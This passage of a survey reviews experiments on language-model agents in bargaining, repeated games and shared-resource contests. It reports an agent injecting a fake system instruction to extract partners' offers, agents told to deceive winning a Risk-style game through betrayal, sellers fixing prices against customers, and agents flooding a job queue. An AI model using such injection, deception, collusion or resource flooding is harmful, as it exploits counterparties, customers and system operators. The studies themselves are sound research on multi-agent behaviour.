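OpenAI's o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up on average 55 percent of its remaining margin per round. At those averages, a seller with a minimum of $100 would open at $304 and then offer about $192, roughly the other models' opening price.

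High opening demands were associated with a larger share, and o3 lost no deals by making them. Refusing to move, however, did lose deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. Abreu and Gul's theory implies that making the first concession hurts the bargainer who makes it, but these models evidently did not exploit o3's concessions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it had the lowest deal rate. It also had the smallest share and the fewest rounds per negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a warning against making AI agents agreeable by default when they have to compete, though the model did reasonably well as a seller.

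o3's share of the gain from a trade depended on its partner. As a seller, it got 88.4 percent when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 67.7 percent when the buyer was another copy of o3. For the 200 products where no price could benefit both sides, o3 as buyer still closed a deal 5 percent of the time, nearly always at the seller's expense. When the seller was GPT-4.1, it closed a deal 11.5 percent of the time.

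Five models are too few to show that o3's high openings caused its success, since o3 may be a better negotiator in other ways. However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) attributes the outcomes of negotiations between language-model agents largely to opening offers and to agents accommodating each other from one turn to the next. It found that the agents could usually state what the other side wanted but made little strategic use of it.

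Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small real market, produced similar results. Agents running on the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would negotiate hard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, aggressive sellers got higher prices, but only because they started with higher asking prices.

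The difference in deal rates helps reconcile the Yale and MIT results. In the MIT final, about a third of negotiations failed, so an agent could gain a lot by keeping its partner in the negotiation. In the Yale tournament, even the worst buyer closed 86 percent of possible deals, which left much less to gain from being agreeable.

### When a refusal costs only a turn

Aggressive offers also did well in a trading game that Qian, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). They had 216 people play in groups of three. Language models and Bayesian agents then played the same games. The Bayesian agents were programs built for this game that updated their estimates of other players' preferences as evidence came in.

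Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another. Each player made three offers, which the other two could accept or refuse.

A Bayesian agent makes the offer with the highest expected gain, which again is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the gain if a partner accepts. Suppose it values blue chips at 20 cents each, knows nothing about the other agents, and offers four blue chips. If it asks for three green chips in return, at least one partner will accept about 91 percent of the time, and the agent's expected gain is 63 cents. If it asks for five, the chance of acceptance falls to 66 percent, but the expected gain rises to $1.12. If both partners refuse the second offer, the agent can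 infer that neither values a blue chip at more than about 62 cents and ask for less next time.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, although their partners often refused their offers. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent and groups of people 59 percent. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave its partners much of the gain, and they usually accepted.

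The rules help explain why aggression looks better in the chip game than in the MIT competition. When an agent in the MIT competition walked away, the whole deal was lost. In the chip game, nobody could leave, and a refusal used up one of nine turns. The Bayesian agents also accepted any offer that left them better off, however lopsided, and did not punish anyone for earlier offers.

Qian and colleagues put each kind of player only with its own kind, and the percentages measure the combined gains of all three players. The results therefore don't show whether a Bayesian agent would beat accommodating ones in the same game. They do show that three self-interested agents can produce more in total than three generous ones. Aggression may not be the reason, however, because the Bayesian agents could also calculate which trades were worth making.

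### Hard bargaining among rivals

*Cooperate to Compete* provides a more direct test because it varies the instructions given to otherwise similar agents. Four players fight for territory in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Each has a secret objective, to hold two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with another and propose a non-binding agreement, such as a truce or a loan of troops.

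The researchers first compared people with AI agents. People won 41.5 percent of their games, while a mix of six language models won 22.0 percent from the same starting positions. People also tended to make more counteroffers and promised much less help. The researchers then gave the agents new instructions based on these differences and ran each version from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won | Effect on its negotiations |
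|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | No conversations at all |
| Told to deal with one partner only | 16.7% | Kept 77% of its agreements, up from 71% |
| Told to negotiate aggressively | 30.9% | 52% of its deals closed without a counteroffer, down from 69% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | Nearly twice as many promises of troops per deal |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceptive messages in 83% of negotiations, up from 21% |

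Compared with the unmodified agent, the agent that could not talk won about half as often, and the agent that talked and demanded more won more often. However, the silent agent did not choose to be silent, and its rivals could not approach it either. The unmodified agent won 36 times, while the three successful prompts produced 50, 50 and 53 wins, so the differences among those three prompts mean little.

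The agent closed 95.1 percent of its negotiations when it bargained aggressively, compared with 93.9 percent before, and it got better terms. Language-model opponents made it easier to improve terms without losing deals, because the unmodified agents accepted most proposals outright.

Deception worked even though players could remember what others had done to them earlier in the game. In one game, the yellow player allied with both blue and green, then persuaded blue to attack green. After blue betrayed yellow, yellow pretended to forgive it, rebuilt the alliance and used blue's troops. On turn 17, yellow betrayed blue and won.

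Two features of the game favour such behaviour. Each player sees only its own actions and those that target it, so other players learn of a betrayal only if the victim tells them, and they may not believe it. The game also ends as soon as somebody wins, so nobody can retaliate against the final betrayal. Because only one player can win, the results measure success relative to rivals and cannot show whether the four players together gained or lost.

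### Stronger and weaker agents

An agent can also take more because it runs on a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a public budget. More capable agents increased the two sides' combined gains but also extracted more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

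A larger total can therefore leave the weaker side worse off. If a better model raised the total from 80 to 90 but reduced its partner's share from half to a third (invented numbers), the partner would get 30 instead of 40. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of capability gaps depended on the type of game and was smallest in treaty bargaining. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

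Other studies disagree about how closely bargaining success follows general capability. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found such a trend among Google's Gemini models but not across all the models it tested. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a model's developer was a better predictor of who gained than a capability ranking.

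In one study, an agent's instructions about patience had the strongest influence on how the gain was divided, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variation. A firm can tell its agent to act patiently regardless of how much delay hurts the firm. But holding out can leave both sides worse off. The agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay used up between 21 and 34 percent of the available gain.

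Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for employees, found instead that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both findings may hold if the instructions differed in kind. Telling an agent to sound tough may change little except its wording, but if it is told that it loses little by waiting, the offers it should accept are different.

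In Project Deal, people represented by stronger models got slightly but consistently better deals. Sellers with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The Decoder reports that the people with the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not realise they were losing out. Someone who does not notice a bad deal has no reason to avoid the same partner next time.

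### Memory and the choice of partner

Whether aggression would have lasting costs depends on what partners remember and whether they can go elsewhere. The main contests differ on both points:

| Contest | Do agents remember a partner? | Can they avoid a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT competition | No | Only by ending the current negotiation |
| Yale price negotiations | No | Only by ending the current negotiation |
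| Chip trading | Within one game of nine offers | They can refuse an offer but cannot leave the group |
| Game based on Risk | Within one game | Yes, they choose whom to talk to, help or attack |

Each pair of agents in the MIT final met six times, twice in each scenario, with no memory of earlier meetings. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, sent its partners what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and last, and many complied. Its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left. This hurt its overall ranking because the organisers scored impressions, but no partner could refuse to meet it again or warn the others. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only single encounters and say the value of warmth could grow or change when agents remember each other.

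The invented sale from earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose each agent keeps bargaining with the same partner until a negotiation fails and the partner leaves for good. The warm agent, with an 80 percent chance of a deal each time, completes an average of four deals and earns an average of $180. The dominant agent averages fewer than two deals and about $111, although it earned more in a single encounter.

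However, if the partner has nobody else to trade with, the dominant agent may benefit from being known as stubborn and get $60 every round, while the warm agent could never get more than $45.

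## Repeated-game experiments with language models

In most of the tournaments, an agent could not punish its partner for its conduct in an earlier deal. This is possible in repeated games, where language models can usually see what the other side did before. Their choices are much simpler, though, as they pick from a few moves or name a number.

### Grudges and low bids

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, ran an early study with OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessors. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never again cooperated with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. With the payoffs used earlier, GPT-4 would get 3 points in each of those rounds and its opponent 0, so GPT-4 had no selfish reason to forgive, and the opponent lost far more from its single defection than it gained. GPT-4 did worse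 in a coordination game much like the choice between two concerts. It kept picking its own favourite when its partner alternated, so the two failed to take turns.

Newer models seem better at coordination and forgiveness. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), ten of twelve models reproduced the human tendency to form conventions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found signalling and forgiveness in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

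In their first game, agents bid for network bandwidth. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the network in proportion to it. Suppose two agents each value the whole network at 2. An agent that bids x against a bid of y then earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the network but earns 0.9.

The agents could not send messages, so they signalled by bidding low. In one game, the first agent dropped its bid to 0.1, while the second dropped only to 0.2. With equal valuations, the first earned 0.57 and the second 1.13. The first agent bid 0.1 again, reasoning that it was still earning more than before and that its partner would probably match the lower bid after seeing it. Over successive runs of ten rounds, the agents' combined profit approached the maximum.

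A selfish partner could have exploited this signal. The best reply to a bid of 0.1 is a bid of about 0.35, which earns the exploiter 1.21 and the signaller 0.35. Matching the low bid would earn each agent 0.9, so the exploiter gains in that round, but the pair's total falls from 1.8 to 1.55.

The second game is a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses how much to produce. The price is 15 minus the total quantity, and an agent's profit is its own quantity times the price. Both agents began at the Nash equilibrium, producing 5 and earning 25 each. In round 2, one cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised its partner's to 30. The partner soon cut its output too, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75 and earning 28.1, the best they could do together.

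Yao and colleagues then made one side defect by producing 5.625. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5, but returned to 3.75 when the defector apologized by cutting its own output to 2.5. At these quantities, the defector gained at most 3.5 points by defecting and lost about 6 or more by apologizing, so it ended up behind. Cooperation also weakened near the known end of the game. One agent raised its output in round 9, and in round 10 the agents stopped trying to preserve cooperation.

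With more than two agents, cooperation formed only if the agents could see each other's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents are not entirely rational, because the total determines each agent's payoff. But an agent that sees only the total cannot tell whom to reward or punish, the difficulty Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin identified.

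The prompt for the bandwidth game already contained most of this strategy. It included an explanation that everybody would profit if all bids fell together, a recommendation to signal with a bid well below the Nash equilibrium, and instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a signalling strategy, but not that it would devise one unprompted. With a plainer prompt to maximise total profit over all rounds, agents changed their actions slowly and the outcome depended on their first moves. With a prompt about the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium.

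The bidders' extra profit came out of the network operator's revenue. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which agents acting as sellers cooperated in a similar way at their customers' expense, apparently without such coaching. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny.

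### What messages add

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of communication. Pairs of GPT-4o agents, each instructed to be cooperative or selfish, played four games either once or for ten rounds. Some pairs wrote to each other in English. Others could exchange only strings of ten numbers and had to work out a meaning for them. In the remaining conditions, the agents saw random numbers or nothing.

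The agents' assigned personalities affected cooperation more than the communication channel did. Two cooperative agents cooperated fully whatever the channel. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, English messages raised cooperation between two selfish agents but lowered it when only one was selfish. In the ten-round version, both of these pairings cooperated most when they used English. Strings of numbers generally produced no more cooperation than random strings.

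Buscemi and colleagues found that repetition often reduced cooperation. However, they compared single-round games with the final round of ten-round games. The agents knew this round was the last, and nobody could punish a defection after it. One of their games, Snowdrift, is normally another name for Hawk–Dove, but the payoffs they list for it (5, 3, 1 and 0) are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results therefore give little evidence on whether messages help in Hawk–Dove, where yielding is the best reply to an aggressor.

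Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found a larger effect in a game of attack and restraint. Its outcomes have the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection. Any attack ends the game, so retaliation is impossible. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, split between four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
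|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same as the first, but with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but agents know there are ten periods | 100% |

Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but nearly all the attacks in the first two conditions came in the first period. The content of the messages therefore can't have caused most of the reduction. More likely, the agents held back because they knew they would be able to talk. The attacks that remained were more often one-sided, which is the best outcome for the attacker and the worst for its partner.

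### Agents that know they are alike

An agent may also cooperate because it believes its partner thinks as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar, as a percentage, the other agent's decision-making was to theirs. The models then played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and five representative models also played four other games.

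Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at the highest scores.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. If a partner that doesn't match is expected to defect, cooperating earns an average of 2 points times that probability, while defecting earns 1 point, so cooperating is better when the probability is above 50 percent. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

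The results for Chicken are more useful to an aggressor. In Kundu and colleagues' version, both drivers get 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither yields, each loses 10. In most cases, the models yielded about 90 percent of the time without a score, which is the rate in the mixed-strategy equilibrium for these payoffs, and every time with a score.

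If its partner yields 90 percent of the time, an agent that always drives straight averages −0.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), the same as if it always yielded. If the partner always yields, driving straight earns 1 and yielding earns 0. By raising the partner's yielding rate from 90 to 100 percent, the similarity score therefore gives driving straight a 1-point advantage over yielding. The aggressor then finishes 2 points ahead of its partner, while the pair's total stays at 0.

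A partner that really was identical would yield too, so the danger comes from similarity scores that are wrong or only partly true. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to a score in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An aggressor that could influence its score might therefore profit from looking similar. However, the experiment did not include an agent that was always aggressive, and over repeated meetings a partner could learn from such an agent's behaviour that the score was misleading.

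At a score of 0 percent, however, Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 70 percent of the time and Gemma 4 31B never did. Their rationale was that a completely different partner would not also drive straight. Two agents that both acted on this rationale would crash into each other.

Actual similarity can also make agents defect together. Anthropic ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator expects 3 points. If its partner is a copy that makes the same calculation and defects at the same time, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they had been getting.

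### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They told each model to maximise its own points and used four games in which selfish play leads to a poor result for everyone: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price between $2 and $5, and the seller with the lower price takes customers from the other.

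The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without extended reasoning. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80 percent chance of playing together again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does, so an agent that delegates can't be exploited. A contract adds payments between the agents. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. The models proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them.

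The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 percent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
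| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these arrangements, the defectors gained at GPT-4o's expense. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the other models cooperated between 9 and 14 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o ended up with less than it would have had if all the models had defected. Selection then removed it, and the surviving defectors had almost no cooperators left to exploit.

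Selection favoured cooperation when games were repeated. This is the strongest evidence so far that capable models do not benefit from withholding cooperation when they keep meeting the same partner. However, Tewolde and colleagues tested only six general-purpose models and did not include agents built to exploit the others. A population of these six models that has settled on cooperation might still be vulnerable to such an agent.

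Reputation produced much less cooperation than repetition, although in theory both can sustain full cooperation if future payoffs matter enough. The models cooperated less often with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that defection may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors may undermine cooperation across the whole group. Cooperation fell further when the models also saw the records of a partner's earlier partners.

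In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent made little difference to cooperation. This fits the theory, because all of these values are above the 50 percent threshold for sustaining cooperation with those payoffs. A test below the threshold would better show whether the models cooperate because another round is likely or would do so anyway.

### Paying into a shared pool

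Two of CoopEval's researchers had also worked on a larger public goods experiment in 2025, which multiplied the shared pool by 1.6. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that answers without extended reasoning, contributed over 90 percent of its tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models in the o1 and o3 series contributed about 40 percent on average. One o1-mini agent wrote that the others usually contributed around 10 tokens, so it could gain by contributing none.

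In each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Llama chose the first group up to 99 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for o1-mini, so the difference in their contributions may be partly due to this choice.

Later results do not show that reasoning consistently makes models selfish. In CoopEval's single-round games, the newer models without extended reasoning defected just as consistently as those with it. In repeated public goods games, people's contributions normally decline. By contrast, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* found that seven of the eleven models with complete results contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and only one contributed less.

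The instructions may explain much of this difference. CoopEval told its models to maximise their own points. In a ten-round public goods game from *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents contributed almost nothing when instructed to maximise final earnings. An agent asked only to get the best result for its user might therefore free-ride.

The option to pay to punish others did not reliably raise contributions among language models, although it does among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* found that it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

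*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents adjust their contributions to the stakes and to their partners. Six agents each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per agent, there is a risk, known to the agents, that a catastrophe destroys everything they kept. Contributing is worthwhile for the group only if that risk exceeds 50 percent.

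Four of the five models contributed close to an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly identified which choice had the higher average payoff, but this barely affected how they played. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units under the original prompt and 0.3 under a neutral prompt that also said only the agent's own final payoff mattered. Grok 4.20 still contributed nearly 37 units under the neutral prompt.

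No model consistently made the most profitable reply to fixed partners. When five partners never pay, the target is unreachable, so any payment is wasted. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still paid about 30 of their 40 units. The other three models paid between 8 and 14 and almost stopped once the target was out of reach. Some agents also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna normally paid about 20 units, but only 10.5 when it played with five Grok agents that overpaid.

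Within any one group, an agent that contributes less than another always has a higher expected payoff, unless a catastrophe is certain to destroy everything. But withholding can still leave that agent much worse off than contributing would have. Suppose every agent pays 2 units each round, except that one skips its last payment. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. At a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, the agent that skipped can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0 each. If it had made the last payment, all of them would have kept 20.

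Agents running on Qwen3-235B often skipped the last payment. Six agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Selection could reward this behaviour, depending on the size of the population. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, Qwen3-235B did best because each agent compared itself only with members of its own group. At a 90 percent risk, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, where groups formed at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk. A company that picks agents for beating the others in one shared pool could therefore end up with agents that ruin the pool.

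### Wording, language and stakes

Small changes to a prompt can alter these results, though some behaviours are more stable than others. In the collective-risk game, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units under every rewording when the risk was above zero. Grok 4.20's average contribution fell from 35 units to 21 under one rewording. Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18 to 35 when the researchers removed two hints about an equal split.

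Framing also affected the results of the similarity experiments. When Kundu and colleagues expressed the same information as a difference, so that "90 percent similar" became "10 percent different", Gemma 4 31B cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no such effect. Most models did cooperate more when mutual cooperation became more valuable relative to defection, as one would expect if they were comparing payoffs.

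Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that older models responded less consistently to the scale of payoffs. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma where the payoffs were penalties, dividing every penalty by 10 made GPT-4o defect more, while Mistral Large tended to defect less. Neither change makes strategic sense, because scaling every penalty equally doesn't change the best choice.

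The models also played the games in English and Vietnamese. In a three-player public goods game, cooperation generally fell faster and further in Vietnamese. In the Vietnamese version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the game and try to increase its penalties. A partner could easily have taken this for aggression.

Direct instructions had a more predictable effect. When the researchers told agents in the public goods game to be selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 percent of the time.

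## Experiments in which agents compete for capacity without negotiating

In most repeated games, an agent can respond to what a particular partner did. But agents that share a server or a power supply may see only how busy the resource was, and may have no way to ask each other who should hold back. Several experiments from 2026 put language models in this position.

### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur published the standard model in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. In the general version, N agents decide at the same time whether to request one unit of a resource that has C units. If C or fewer agents request a unit, each gets one. If more do, the system overloads and nobody gets anything.

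When N agents share C units of capacity and cannot communicate, they can match demand to capacity on average by each requesting one unit with probability C/N. With three agents and one unit, each agent requests with probability 1/3. On average, nobody requests in (2/3)³ = 8/27 of rounds, and exactly one agent requests in 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. In the remaining 7/27, about 26 percent, at least two agents request and the system overloads.

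An aggressive agent could exploit this policy. Suppose one agent requests the unit in every round while the other two still request it in one round in three. The aggressor gets the unit whenever neither of the others requests it, which is 44 percent of the time, up from 15 percent. The other two never get it, because each of their requests collides with the aggressor's. The group still uses the unit in 44 percent of rounds, but overloads rise from 26 to 56 percent. If a second agent also requests the unit in every round, no agent gets it.

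### Agents that keep requesting

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 runs of this game with language models, using 154 agents in all. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. The agents knew the group size and the capacity and saw recent attendance, but could not communicate. An agent scored a point for requesting capacity when there was room or for staying out during an overload, and lost a point otherwise.

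With four agents and two units of capacity, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8 percent. The random policy would overload it in 31 percent. Mori and Johnson caution that model size may not explain the difference between larger and smaller models, because their runs also varied in capacity, group size, personality prompts and the method of adding randomness. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

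The personality prompts had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, groups told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, compared with 70 percent for groups told to be contrarian, 81 percent for those told to follow trends and 89 percent for those told to be optimistic.

Mori and Johnson then sorted the agents into three groups by behaviour. The labels are confusing, since the "aggressive" agents requested less often than the "opportunistic" ones. The last column below is the difference between the two before it:

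| Label | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request and an overload | Rounds in which the agent got a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 38.0% |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 10.8% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

The agents that requested most often got a unit much less often than the moderate ones, though more often than the cautious ones. Three agents requested a unit in every round and never got one.

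The paper does not establish whether aggression raised an agent's score. It gives no total scores for the three groups, and an agent could also score by staying out. The groups also mix agents from different games, so a moderate agent may have succeeded because its partners were cautious or because its game had more capacity.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Nineteen of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models were in the "aggressive" group. With two units, an overload takes requests from at least three of the four agents. If these were the runs that overloaded 72.5 percent of the time, the average agent would have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds, far above the aggressive group's average of 20.6 percent.

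In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents running on very small models compete for one unit. The system overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet some agents won 84 percent of rounds. Staying out during an overload again counted as a win, and requesting could win only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload. These agents must therefore have won mostly by staying out, so their win rate does not show that they profited from overloads.

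### Draining a shared reserve

Overuse can do more lasting damage when a resource has to regrow than in the El Farol problem, where the full capacity is available again in the next round. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds, without telling them when the run would end. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

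Each agent represented a household that needed 10 kWh at night and produced a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day. It could store its surplus, give some to the reserve, cut its own demand or draw from the reserve. If the reserve ran short, backup power from the grid made up the difference.

Each agent could see its own situation, the reserve's level and condition, and the expected inflow, but could not send messages or see what the others had drawn or contributed. Each agent's instructions were to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve it.

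If every agent stored its surplus and met its full demand, the four together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full (30 kWh). Under the harshest setting, it gained 9.17 kWh a round at that level, about 6.9 when a quarter full and nothing when empty. Drawing 11 kWh therefore lowered both the reserve and the next inflow. At the start, the agents could have kept the reserve steady if each had given up about 0.46 of its 10 kWh.

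Most groups did not hold back enough. At the harshest setting and with little reasoning, 29 of 30 groups emptied the reserve. They needed between 93 and 99 percent of their backup power in the second half of the run, because they had met their early needs at the expense of their own later supply.

In the abundance controls, where the reserve could refill at least as fast as the agents needed, it stayed at or very near its most productive level. The prompt and the available actions therefore did not by themselves cause the agents to drain the reserve. These controls don't show that the agents could restrain themselves, because full use was sustainable.

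Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if each household maximised its own long-run service. Such households preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, but with 0.90 they drained it about as badly as the language models did. The models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

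All four agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment also can't show whether one heavy user would do better than three restrained ones.

### Flooding a queue

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that submitted requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

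If a rejected request carries almost no penalty, the queue resembles a Hawk–Dove game with a low penalty for clashing, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When every agent asks more often, none gains an advantage, and the extra requests use up bandwidth.

Anthropic presents the test as an example of similar agents making the same decision. The test shows the extent of the flooding, but Anthropic does not report how many jobs each agent completed or how many a less insistent group would have completed. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the most persistent agent completed the most jobs or how much work the group lost.

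### Crowding without aggression

Agents can also waste capacity when none of them can take more than its share. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

When the agents learned only which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents ended up on one road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Yet the crowding continued for all 100 rounds of the longer runs.

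Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. The people had shorter trips because they chose differently from the agents, without having to take anything from them.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found similar crowding on simulated computing services. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. Service A had failed and then recovered, but the status report, two rounds out of date, still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine jobs remained for the final round, when A could complete six and B could complete two. All nine agents saw a record of a successful request to A, but none could see what the others were choosing.

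Every agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose A, so six jobs finished and B went unused. If just one agent had chosen B, it would have been certain to finish its job, but at A it had a two-thirds chance. Telling agents on two other models how many jobs remained did not remove the crowding.

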